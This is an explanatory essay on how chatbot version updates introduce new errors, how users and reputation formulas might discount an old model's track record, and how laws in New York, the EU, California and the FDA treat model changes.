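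In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested the obvious guess that the correct answers lost in an update are the ones the old version was already unsure about. They studied five updates of small open-weight models, each of which raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 points. They ranked the questions the old version had answered correctly by how confident it had been, then checked whether the new version got the less confident ones wrong. They scored the ranking on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

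On a broad multiple-choice test, the scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, so the old version's uncertainty was a fairly good warning. On two sets of short programming problems, the scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.70. None of the other signals tested worked across all tasks and updates either.

When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. A person who had seen the old version get such questions right would have no reason to check the new answer. Sheng and Lu could read the models' internal probabilities, but chatbot users see only the text, which may sound equally sure whether the answer is right or wrong.

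### Training that preserves old successes

A company could avoid negative flips by never changing the model, but it would also keep every old mistake. Yan and colleagues designed focal distillation to keep only the successes. While the new model learns the task, it is also rewarded for producing outputs close to the old model's. Matching those outputs counts six times as much on examples the old model got right as on those it got wrong.

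One test of focal distillation used an image model trained twice on the same photos. Without the method, the second model got 6.44 percent of the test images wrong after the first had got them right. With it, these negative flips fell to 2.35 percent, and the new model's error rate rose only slightly, from 30.29 to 30.47 percent. The loss of accuracy was greater when the new model was larger and better than the old one. The upgrade alone cut the error rate by 4.4 points, but with focal distillation it cut the rate by 3.7, while negative flips fell from 4.89 to 2.92 percent. Giving more weight in training to images the old model got right doesn't always help. When those images counted 21 times as much, the new model made more errors and had more negative flips than with no special training.

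Combining models works better still. Yan and colleagues averaged the outputs of 16 separately trained models, both before and after the update, and got a flip rate of 1.70 percent and fewer errors. But they consider this impractical on a large scale, because a company would have to run 16 models for every request. Later work on image models has looked for methods that need less computation. *ELODI* (2022) studies how to match the consistency of such a group while running only one model. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) keeps accuracy competitive but requires training one additional model for reference.

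For language models, Echterhoff and colleagues add a compatibility adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one task. During training, the adapter learns from the new model when it predicts the next word correctly and from the old model when it doesn't. In the first Llama example, this cut negative flips from 10.3 to 6.1 percent and raised accuracy from 72.9 to 79.5 percent, perhaps because the adapter combined the two models' knowledge. The method worked less well when the old model performed poorly. Phi 1 solved only 3.4 percent of the mathematics problems, and learning from it lowered its successor's score from 30 to 27 percent and barely reduced negative flips.

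Bansal and colleagues' own remedy also penalizes new errors during training. The developer sets the size of the penalty and so decides how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. All these methods need examples with known right answers. A company can collect them for one task, but nobody has them for everything people ask a chatbot. Its examples may not cover the bookkeeper's questions about gift baskets.

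A provider could also keep the old model and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10 percent of requests. In the clearest success, accuracy on a set of 164 programming problems rose by 1.8 points, or about three more problems solved. In other cases, the old model's mistakes canceled out much of the benefit. The method also requires the provider to keep running a model it may want to retire.

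### How people revise their trust

Better training reduces the number of surprises, but users have to deal with the rest. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether users can tell that an update has made a system worse. The 280 participants watched a simulated agent collect colored balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its moves. In each of five rounds, the program then picked the updated agent that best matched the corrections. The researchers warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse.

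Most participants saw the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, and another on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. When the update had made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, the first group chose the better agent only 42.0 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The second group chose it 72.7 percent of the time.

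A familiar example, such as the question that annoyed a user last week, is thus a poor test of an update, because the new version may have improved on exactly that example. A more revealing comparison is harder to offer. Solomon and colleagues could pick the most informative board because they knew how to score every move, but a chatbot's maker has no single score for all its users and little commercial reason to show the worst new mistakes.

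It is less clear whether announcing an update helps. Another group in the grid experiment got only a text notice, but the program then adopted every update automatically, so these participants had nothing to decide. They ended up with worse agents than the people who saw the most revealing board. Solomon and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which telling people that a model had been updated could help restore their trust after failures. In another they cite, by Zhang and colleagues, people often kept their trust even when an update had reduced performance. Restored trust helps users only if the update fixed the failures, so a notice reading only "improved" could do harm.

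People also respond to changes that have nothing to do with accuracy. In *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default, with advice from an AI that explained its reasons. Halfway through, an update gave some of them very different explanations, while everyone's recommendations stayed the same. Participants noticed the new explanations, but the study found no reliable change in how often they followed the advice. Those judging loans, who had some knowledge of the subject, reported more trust when the explanations moved closer to their existing beliefs and less when the explanations moved further away. A change in a chatbot's tone could likewise raise or lower trust without changing how often it is right.

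In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants who corrected an image-detection system trusted it less than those who only watched, whether or not they had seen its accuracy change. The study detected no significant effect of the change in accuracy itself. This suggests that finding mistakes can affect trust more than the trend in accuracy does, though it doesn't prove that people ignored the trend.

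According to Wang and Yin's summary, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) and *Second chance for a first impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) both stress how much later trust depends on a good start. The 2020 study also found that people who knew enough about the subject could adjust their trust as they watched the system perform. People without that knowledge would probably be slower to notice that GPT-5 had recovered after its router broke on launch day.

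### The missing experiment with chatbots

These experiments used production lines, grids, mushrooms and photos. Nobody seems to have repeated Bansal and colleagues' experiment with a chatbot, which would mean letting people learn one version's weak spots, replacing it with a more accurate version and scoring the work they then produce. The counts of negative flips show that chatbot updates introduce mistakes that could catch users out, but not how often they do. Users may check answers too rarely for their habits to matter, or they may notice new mistakes quickly. People who protested against the loss of GPT-4o described having to relearn how to work with its successors, but their accounts don't show how many errors they missed.

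*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) examines a related question, how experience with an AI in one task shapes expectations in the next, but the task changes rather than the model version. It uses data from 240 people who each made 30 decisions on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) describes an experiment on silent updates in which participants identified people from history over many trials, without being told which model was helping them or whether it had changed. The design separates the effect of a real model change from the effect of believing the model has changed, since that belief alone might alter how people behave.

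A chatbot version of the experiment would need both parts, because some users suspect updates that never happened and others miss real ones. Researchers would also have to count the mistakes that users don't catch. Wang and Yin's participants changed how much they said they trusted the AI but did not clearly change how often they followed it, so a questionnaire about trust could fail to measure the harm.

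## How much an old track record says about a new version

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how people who know little about a subject can decide which expert to believe. He thought an expert's track record might be their best evidence. But a novice can't tell which of the expert's earlier answers were right.

Goldman's solution is that many answers become easy to check later. Few people alive in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still see that it runs after the repair. Novices can infer that a person who is repeatedly right about such things has some special knowledge or method, even if they don't understand it. The evidence is strongest for questions with many possible answers, because it is hard to pick the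 right medicine out of thousands by luck. Correct answers to yes-or-no questions are weaker evidence. In 2023, GPT-4's answers about whether numbers were prime scored no better than a program that looked only at the last digit.

Users can build up a record of a chatbot's accuracy in the same way. The bookkeeper learns whether an answer about sales tax was right when the state tax office replies to her, and a programmer learns whether code works by running it. But Goldman's argument concerns one individual who keeps being right, whereas the model behind a chatbot's name can change overnight.

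Goldman thinks it plausible that people trained by proven experts have comparable knowledge and methods, though some experts teach better than others. A new model may learn partly from an older one's answers, as in distillation, but the company also trains it on other material, so it is more like a later graduate of the same school than the old expert's apprentice.

### Whose record it is

Suppose a chatbot answered 95 of the bookkeeper's last 100 tax questions correctly. Its maker then replaces it with a new version under the same name, which gets 6 of her next 10 right. Counting only the current snapshot, its record is 60 percent. Counting every answer from the product, the record is 101 out of 110, or 92 percent. She could also count every model in the same family, or everything the company has released, and get other figures. Her next answer will belong to all four groups, so the facts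 alone don't tell her which figure to use.

Philosophers call this the generality problem. It arose as an objection to process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine a woman named Smith who looks out of a window and recognizes a maple tree. Only types of events can be reliable or unreliable, and her looking belongs to countless types that differ greatly in reliability. It is an act of seeing, an identification of a tree by its leaves, and a judgment about a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a pane of glass. Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, gives a simpler example. Someone reads in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, that Barack Obama is president. Believing what newspapers print is reliable, but believing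 what The Onion prints is not.

Conee and Feldman require a solution to the generality problem to follow a general rule, give sensible verdicts and base those verdicts on reliability. They conclude that the prospects for one are "worse than bleak." The problem may not be limited to reliabilism, since Bishop argues that it affects every plausible theory of justification.

A chatbot user doesn't need a general theory, only a group of past answers that predicts the next ones well. Conee and Feldman's demand for a general rule is still useful to her because it guards against choosing that group case by case to suit a conclusion. Someone does this when they credit a chatbot with its old successes but blame its old mistakes on "the previous model."

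A narrow group of past answers, such as this snapshot's answers about gift baskets, closely resembles the next question but may contain only three cases, while a wide group contains hundreds, many of them irrelevant. An AI system may also be reliable for the questions a person actually asks but unreliable across all possible inputs. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman considers people who form beliefs from an AI system's output and proposes measuring reliability only over cases similar in content and input to the one at hand. On that view, the chatbot's poems shouldn't affect the bookkeeper's trust in its tax answers.

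The group of cases counted in a track record also needs limits in time. In *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, Frise (2017) gives the example of storm forecasts, which improved with better instruments and may get worse if the climate becomes more erratic. Counting every forecast ever made can give a different verdict from counting only those made around now, and Frise finds fault with every time limit he considers. A 2019 reply, *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?*, disputes that this gives a new reason to reject reliabilism and finds serious difficulties in how to interpret his argument. For chatbots, update dates offer a less arbitrary boundary than calendar dates, provided the company announces its updates.

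### Discounting the old answers

The bookkeeper doesn't have to choose between counting the old answers in full and ignoring them. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed a method for rating people who trade online, on sites such as eBay. After r good outcomes and s bad ones, it estimates the chance of a good outcome next time as

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The extra numbers reflect a uniform prior, which assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely before any evidence arrives. With no evidence, the formula gives 50 percent. With 95 correct answers out of 100, it gives 96/102, or about 94 percent.

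Because people's behavior changes, Jøsang and Ismail multiply older feedback by a number between 0 and 1, which they call a forgetting factor. It works as a discount factor, although they use "discounting" to mean giving less weight to ratings from people with poor reputations. At 1, older feedback keeps its full weight, and at 0, only the latest feedback counts. They apply the factor with each new rating, but for a chatbot it makes more sense to apply it once, when an update arrives.

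Suppose an update cuts the weight of the old answers to a fifth. The 95 right and 5 wrong answers then count as 19 and 1, and the estimate is 20/22, or 91 percent. The estimate falls only three points but becomes much less certain. Before the update, the true rate had a 95 percent chance of lying between 89 and 98 percent. Afterward, that range is 76 to 99 percent, so new evidence can move the estimate more easily.

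| Discount factor | Old answers counted (right, wrong) | Estimate before new tests | Estimate after 6 right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95, 5 | 94% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 19, 1 | 91% | 81% |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 50% | 58% |

No one has measured the right factor for weighting a chatbot's old track record after an update. To measure it, researchers would have to ask the same questions before and after many updates, then find the factor that best predicted the new scores. The repeat tests published so far cover too few updates for that.

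Designers of reputation systems have also had to decide how quickly to discount old evidence. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, found nothing in the literature to justify a particular rate. They point out that discounting can help if behavior switches between states, but is a mistake if behavior never changes, because it throws away good evidence. Heavy discounting also makes strong certainty impossible. If each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, the weights (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) never add up to more than 10, so a thousand correct answers count for no more than ten undiscounted ones.

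A single factor may also be too crude. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, argues that it is better to ask which part of a conclusion depends on the current system. Accuracy scores, rankings and refusals can change with one release, whereas findings about how people learn or whom they trust may last much longer. Nobody has yet validated Iacono's classification, but it fits the bookkeeper's case. Her chatbot's score on gift baskets may not hold after the next update. If she has also found that she tends to miss errors in long answers, that will probably still be true.

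### How a record ages

When an update is silent, the user doesn't know when to discount the old record. She can assume there is some chance each month of a change that makes the record a poor guide. If that chance is 10 percent, the record has a 90 percent chance of still applying after one month, 81 percent after two (0.9 × 0.9), and about 28 percent after a year (0.9¹²).

| Monthly chance of a material change | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
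|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 20% | 51% | 26% | 7% |

The 10 percent is only an illustration. The hourly checks by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues in 2025 found fewer than 5 suspected changes a month per hundred endpoints, and the daily checks in 2026 found about 20. Both methods detect changes far too small for users to notice, so these figures probably overstate how often a fixed model name changes in a way that matters. But they don't cover the chatbots themselves. ChatGPT's nine numbered releases came about two months apart on average, so someone who always uses the newest model faces more frequent changes than either project found.

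A 28 percent chance that an old record still applies can give a different estimate from a discount factor of 0.28. Suppose the model either hasn't changed, so its record of 95 right out of 100 counts in full, or has changed so much that the record counts for nothing. The new version then gets 6 out of 10 right. A fixed discount factor of 0.28 would put its accuracy at 84 percent. But a chatbot that was still right 95 percent of the time would miss four or more questions out of ten only about once in a thousand tries. Bayes' rule, which adjusts a probability to new evidence, therefore lowers the chance that the old record still applies from 28 to about 1 percent, which gives an estimated accuracy of 59 percent.

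If the new version gets all 10 right, the chance that the record applies rises to 71 percent, and the estimate is 94 percent. This calculation uses the new results to judge whether the old ones still apply, whereas a fixed discount factor averages the two even when they contradict each other. The calculation's weakness is that it assumes a change wipes out everything. Most updates keep much of what the old version could do, so after a disappointing test the sensible estimate is probably between 59 and 84 percent.

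### Traits that outlast a model

Some parts of a record may still apply even after a complete change of model. In Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring, this depends on whether a trait belongs to a single model or to a whole class of models that share it, perhaps because their makers trained them on similar data. It also depends on whether the organization that relies on the evidence or an outside provider controls changes to the model.

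Facchini proposes that traits shared by models under a provider's control persist when the provider changes the model, while evidence about one specific model expires. Neither the organization using the model nor a regulator can tell from the evidence or the model's answers when this happens. The organization therefore ends up defending a model it doesn't control with evidence about one that may be gone. Facchini's measurements fit this theory, since the preference for founders from elite universities appeared in every model while its size kept changing.

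Facchini also names results that would have counted against the theory. The preference could have disappeared in the successors, the successors could have matched their predecessors exactly, or providers could have been bound to announce changes in advance. None of this happened. But Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those data fit the theory but don't really test it. The other combinations of the two conditions remain untested. For example, by Facchini's reasoning, a hospital's test results for an open-weight model on its own computers should hold until the hospital changes the model.

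The theory is about bias, and applying it to accuracy takes some care. If models from several companies all sometimes invent references, a user should expect the next version to do so too. If only one version of one chatbot handles gift baskets well, she has less reason to expect that of its successor. But companies work hard to remove factual errors, and probably much less hard to remove biases such as a preference for Harvard. Iacono cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5 made about 45 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on typical user questions with web search. So even a shared weakness can shrink quickly once the companies train against it.

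### Starting again from zero

A cautious user might discard the old record at every update. Facchini's argument supports this, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims an old result is still valid. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) likewise argues that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence when the model changes materially. The paper adds that if models change too fast for anyone to collect that evidence, a proposed use may be impractical, but the old evidence still doesn't apply.

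Starting from zero, though, the formula puts the chance of a right answer at 50 percent before any new test, which is implausibly low for an update to a good chatbot. The bookkeeper can make a better estimate without using her own record. Suppose published tests show current chatbots getting nine in ten such questions right, and she counts this as ten answers of her own, nine of them right. If the new version then gets 6 out of 10 right, her estimate is 15/20, or 75 percent, instead of 58 percent. The 58 percent estimate was low as much because of the uniform prior as because of the new version's answers.

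She would also lose useful material by discarding everything. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, testers can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures, reference answers and evidence about the parts of the work that haven't changed. Even if her old score no longer applies, she can test the new version with her 100 old questions and the answers she has since confirmed, as long as the tax rules are the same and the model's maker hasn't trained on the questions.

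### Counting on newer models to be better

One argument for continuing to trust a chatbot after an update is that new models are usually better than old ones. On average this is well supported. Iacono lists gains of about 6 to 15 points on four tests when GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5, and a jump from 33 to 75 percent on a set of programming tasks between GPT-4o and GPT-5. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the tools and prompts around the models sometimes changed too. Yu and colleagues also found that after a successful upgrade, returning to the previous model can lose many more correct answers than the upgrade lost.

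But even if updates are usually better, a particular one may be worse, and a better one may still make new mistakes. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues work out how much this matters when critical software is replaced, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. French railway law and the US process for approving some medical devices similarly require a new product to be at least equivalent to an existing one.

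Let p be the old system's known failure rate, and c the confidence that the new system is no worse. If it is no worse, it fails at most at the rate p. If it is worse, nothing limits how bad it might be, so the cautious assumption is that it always fails. The expected failure rate is therefore at most

c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p) × c

If the old version was wrong 5 percent of the time and the user is 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse, the user should expect an error rate of at most 14.5 percent, nearly three times the old rate. Ten of those 14.5 points come from the 10 percent chance that the new version is worse, assuming that it would then always be wrong. That assumption is extreme for a chatbot. If a worse version would be wrong at most 20 percent of the time, the maximum falls to 6.5 percent. So the belief that newer models are better can justify a good deal of trust,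 but only if the user has some idea of how bad a worse version could be.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using an old system's record as the starting point for judging a new one, even when the new one is certainly better. For example, suppose an old chatbot is equally likely to be flawless or to get half of all tax questions wrong. Ten correct answers in a row make the second possibility very unlikely, and the expected error rate drops to 0.05 percent. Then an update lowers the error rate in the second case to 5 percent. Ten correct answers from the new chatbot are much weaker evidence that it is flawless, because a chatbot with a 5 percent error rate would give them 60 percent of the time. After those ten answers, its expected error rate is still 1.9 percent. Someone who judged the new chatbot by the old one's possible error rates would get an estimate almost forty times too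 low.

### Relying on the company's record

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outlast their models, so a user might trust the maker instead. Engineers use this argument too. Littlewood and colleagues describe assessors who conclude that a new system will be reliable because the same good development process has produced many reliable ones. But the argument works only if the earlier systems resemble the new one in what they do and where they are used, which is hard to show for software.

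A company's record also contains far fewer cases than it seems to. The bookkeeper may have a thousand checked answers, but if they come from ten successive versions, she has seen only nine updates. If none of the nine made her answers worse, Jøsang and Ismail's formula gives a 10/11 chance, or 91 percent, that the next update won't either. If one of the nine did, the chance is 9/11, or 82 percent. Another thousand answers from the current version wouldn't change these figures, because they aren't evidence about the next update.

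She can thus use the company's record to judge how confident to be that the next version is no worse, which is the c in Littlewood and colleagues' formula. If the old version was wrong 5 percent of the time, a confidence of 91 percent gives a worst-case error rate of about 14 percent, and a confidence of 82 percent gives about 22 percent. Even nine updates in a row that made nothing worse don't justify treating the new version as if it had already passed her tests.

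A company's history can show whether it announces changes, admits faults and keeps its word. In Facchini's two checkable cases, OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. A user who depends on a particular version should take that into account, but it is little evidence of whether the next answer on gift baskets will be right, because a company's openness doesn't determine the quality of its model.

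A good reputation can also harm the people who rely on it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by praising each other. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset its owner can cash in, and they note that feedback disappears when a trader changes names. A chatbot's maker can likewise give a cheaper model a trusted name, or escape a bad reputation by retiring the name. The declines that companies have explained so far look more like faults and misjudged trade-offs than deliberate attempts to exploit a good reputation, but either way, users' trust would take time to fall after quality dropped.

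Goldman gives another reason to be cautious about what companies publish on their own products. He cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. No source cited here makes the same comparison for chatbots, but DeepSeek's changelog, which reported only scores that went up, is the kind of record that a company's incentive to favor its own product would produce.

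### Trusting only recent tests

Recent tests avoid most of these difficulties, but a newly published study may have tested old models. Iacono examined 40 AI model studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. When a study came out, the newest model in it was typically 281 days old. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post before peer review. However, the newest models in three preprints from July 15, 2026, were between 455 and 722 days old.

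In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one model already had a public successor when the study appeared. Only seven identified a model as precisely as a dated snapshot does, and only three clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety with an AI model's help, and no second person checked the selection, so the figures don't describe the whole field. They do show that a reader should look for the test date and the exact model rather than rely on the publication date.

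A user can test the current version herself, but her tests will be small. If it answers 6 out of 10 questions correctly and she has no other evidence, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 percent. Ten questions can reveal a collapse in accuracy, as they did in the example, but not a rise in errors from 5 to 10 percent. Rare, serious mistakes are even harder to detect. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* also warns against deploying a high-stakes system to learn whether it is safe, because any failures would harm the people affected.

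Goldman's criterion depends on answers becoming checkable, and for some questions that takes years, so a chatbot can't have a recent track record on them. Suppose the state audits the bookkeeper's client three years after she filed a return with the chatbot's help, and she learns only then whether the advice was right. If the chatbot has a 10 percent chance of changing materially each month, there is a 2 percent chance that the finding still applies to the version she is using. For questions like these, she can either check the advice against the tax rules when she gets it or rely on evidence about a version that is probably gone.

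## Legal duties when a model changes

A bookkeeper who uses a chatbot can decide for herself how much to discount its old record, but the law requires an employer that uses AI to rank job applicants to have evidence about the tool, and may limit how long that evidence counts. In New York City, the evidence expires after a year. In the European Union and California, a change to a model can create new duties if it is large enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get many changes authorized in advance.

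### A one-year audit in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that scores, classifies or ranks people for hiring or promotion and substantially assists or replaces human judgment. A recruiter who had ChatGPT rank applicants and considered nothing else would probably be using such software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

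Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may not use a tool whose last bias audit is more than a year old. An independent auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool advances, then divides each share by the highest one. In one of the rule's examples, 44 percent of Black applicants and 52 percent of white applicants advance, so Black applicants have an "impact ratio" of 0.84.

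The rule doesn't list any update that would end an audit's validity early. Suppose a screening tool ran on deepseek-chat and an auditor examined it on September 20, 2025. DeepSeek put four more models behind that name by the following April, but the audit would have remained valid until September 2026. A new system prompt, router or filter wouldn't have invalidated it either. A lawyer could argue that a tool with a new model is a different tool and needs its own audit, but the rule doesn't define when a changed tool counts as a different one.

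The audit's data can also hide an update. Auditors normally have to use records of the tool's actual decisions, which may cover several years. Suppose a tool always advances 50 percent of men, but advances 47.5 percent of women for two years and 35 percent in the third, after an update. If the same number of women apply each year, their combined impact ratio is 0.87, but the current version's is 0.70. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the audit would miss a serious problem. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an auditor may limit the data to a certain period but should explain why. An auditor could therefore count only the decisions made since the last update, if the vendor had disclosed it.

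The employer, not the vendor that updates the tool, is responsible for the audit. The employer must tell applicants at least 10 business days in advance that it uses such a tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. It must also publish the date of the last audit and the date it began using the tool. Neither date shows whether the vendor has changed the tool since. The law doesn't require employers to act on an audit's results, though anti-discrimination laws still apply.

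The city's DCWP page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still states the one-year rule. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a company to carry out a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. The assessment must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The company must repeat the assessment if it later makes a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the company did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

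The definition depends on a change's effect, not on which part of the system changes. If a vendor adds a line to its hiring tool's system prompt about how to treat career gaps, the change could count if the vendor had not planned it and it makes the rankings more biased. Adding a router that sends long applications to a weaker model, or a filter that blocks résumés mentioning an illness, could also count. A line that only changes the tool's greeting would not count.

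The harder case is a hiring tool that runs on another company's model. The definition doesn't mention who makes the change, so a new model behind an API name could count even if the vendor had done nothing. The vendor must monitor its system for as long as it is in use, but on Facchini's reading, the Act sets no notice period for changes to the underlying model. The Act does require the two companies to agree in writing on information and assistance, and they could include a notice period in that agreement.

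These rules don't apply yet. According to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope, the EU has postponed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028, for systems built into products. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026. Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) describes draft guidelines that cover only which systems are high-risk. Guidance on the obligations will come later.

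Once the rules apply, employers will have to tell applicants that they use a high-risk system, but not that it has changed. A chatbot for everyday questions is generally not high-risk. Its developer must make clear that people are talking to an AI, but need not announce a new model.

### General-purpose models

Since August 2025, the Act has also applied to makers of the general-purpose models behind chatbots. They must keep each model's technical documentation up to date, give it to authorities on request, and give a shorter version to companies that build products on the model. They don't have to publish the documentation.

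The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Signatories agree to update a model's documentation when they release a new version and to keep the old copies for ten years. For the most advanced models, which may pose risks to society as a whole, they also send the EU's AI Office a safety report. They must update the report if they have good reason to think their argument for accepting those risks no longer holds, for instance after further post-training or after giving the model new tools or more computing power per answer.

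A new prompt, router or filter would therefore require a new report only if it materially affected those risks. When OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026, the model probably became less capable and so no more dangerous. The safety reports are meant to identify models that become more dangerous, but the updates that upset users have mostly made a model less accurate, more flattering or less familiar.

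Abraham and Bucknall point out that the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models use computing power as an indicative threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Rewriting a system prompt or a routing rule uses no computing power for training, so it would not reach that threshold.

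### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The report includes basics such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

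The law does not define "substantially modified." Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a report, so whether a new prompt, router or filter counts depends mostly on the company's own criteria. Users can read any report on the company's website, which gives them more access than the EU's documentation duties do. But a company whose criteria cover only catastrophic risk could make an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 without publishing a report.

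### Changes agreed in advance

A medical device maker normally needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception called the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on it for AI devices two years later. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

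Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumors on chest scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software twice a year on scans from new hospitals. The company would test each new version on 1,000 scans kept out of training and release it only if it found at least as many tumors as the current version without raising more false alarms. Training the software to find broken ribs as well would fall outside the plan and probably need a new application.

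The same approach could cover a new filter or routing rule, because the FDA regulates the device's software as a whole. The agency also recommends telling users that a device has such a plan and describing the updates made under it. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that a company planned in its first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

A plan like this works because the software has one intended use and a result the maker can measure. A chatbot has no such defined use, but a company could write a plan for a narrow product built on a chatbot, such as a tool that answers questions about sales tax.

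| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does a new prompt, router or filter count? | What users learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Not by itself | That the employer uses a tool, and the date of its audit |
| EU, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | That a system is in use |
| EU, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, Code voluntary | For safety reports, only if it materially affects major risks | Usually nothing about a single update |
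| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Depends largely on the developer's own criteria | A report on the developer's website, if the change counts |
| FDA change plans | Available for authorized devices | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | That a plan exists, and what changed, if the maker follows the guidance |

### Proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty. The last column of the table adds recent cases that would probably qualify.

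| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty | Possible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation | The new safety classifier for Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
| Drift | A measurable change in the answers to a large fixed set of prompts | Updated documentation | gpt-4.1's changed investment decisions, 2025 to 2026 |
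| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | A logged disclosure within a fixed period | The word limits in Claude Code, April 2026 |

The component trigger would help ordinary users most, because it covers changes that current rules mostly miss and doesn't depend on a test score. It would not have caught Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault, which followed a rewrite of the code that picks tokens, because that code is not on the list. The drift trigger might have caught it, but only if the test prompts reached the faulty servers often enough.

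Facchini proposes that every API response state which model the customer requested and which one answered, and include a fingerprint, a code that changes when the system does. When Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash to a newer model, this record would have shown the switch in the first response. It would be less useful for detecting changes in how a provider runs the same model. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew sharply within five weeks while the model name in its responses stayed the same. A fingerprint would help there only if it also covered the serving software.

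An announced retirement, a redirect or a changed fingerprint would trigger a new audit, replacing or adding to the annual one. Facchini also suggests auditing a whole series of models for traits that persist between versions, and writing notice periods and stability guarantees into contracts. Organizations would also have to record their own prompts and scoring rules. Facchini could rule out a changed prompt as the reason for gpt-4.1's different answers because the prompt files from both years were byte-for-byte identical.

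### Costs, thresholds and delays

Audits after every change could become expensive. An employer whose tool ran on deepseek-chat would have needed about six audits a year instead of one. One of the models behind that name was in use for only seven days, so it would have been almost impossible to audit using the tool's past decisions, which New York's rule relies on. When there are too few real decisions, the rule allows the employer to use artificial test data instead.

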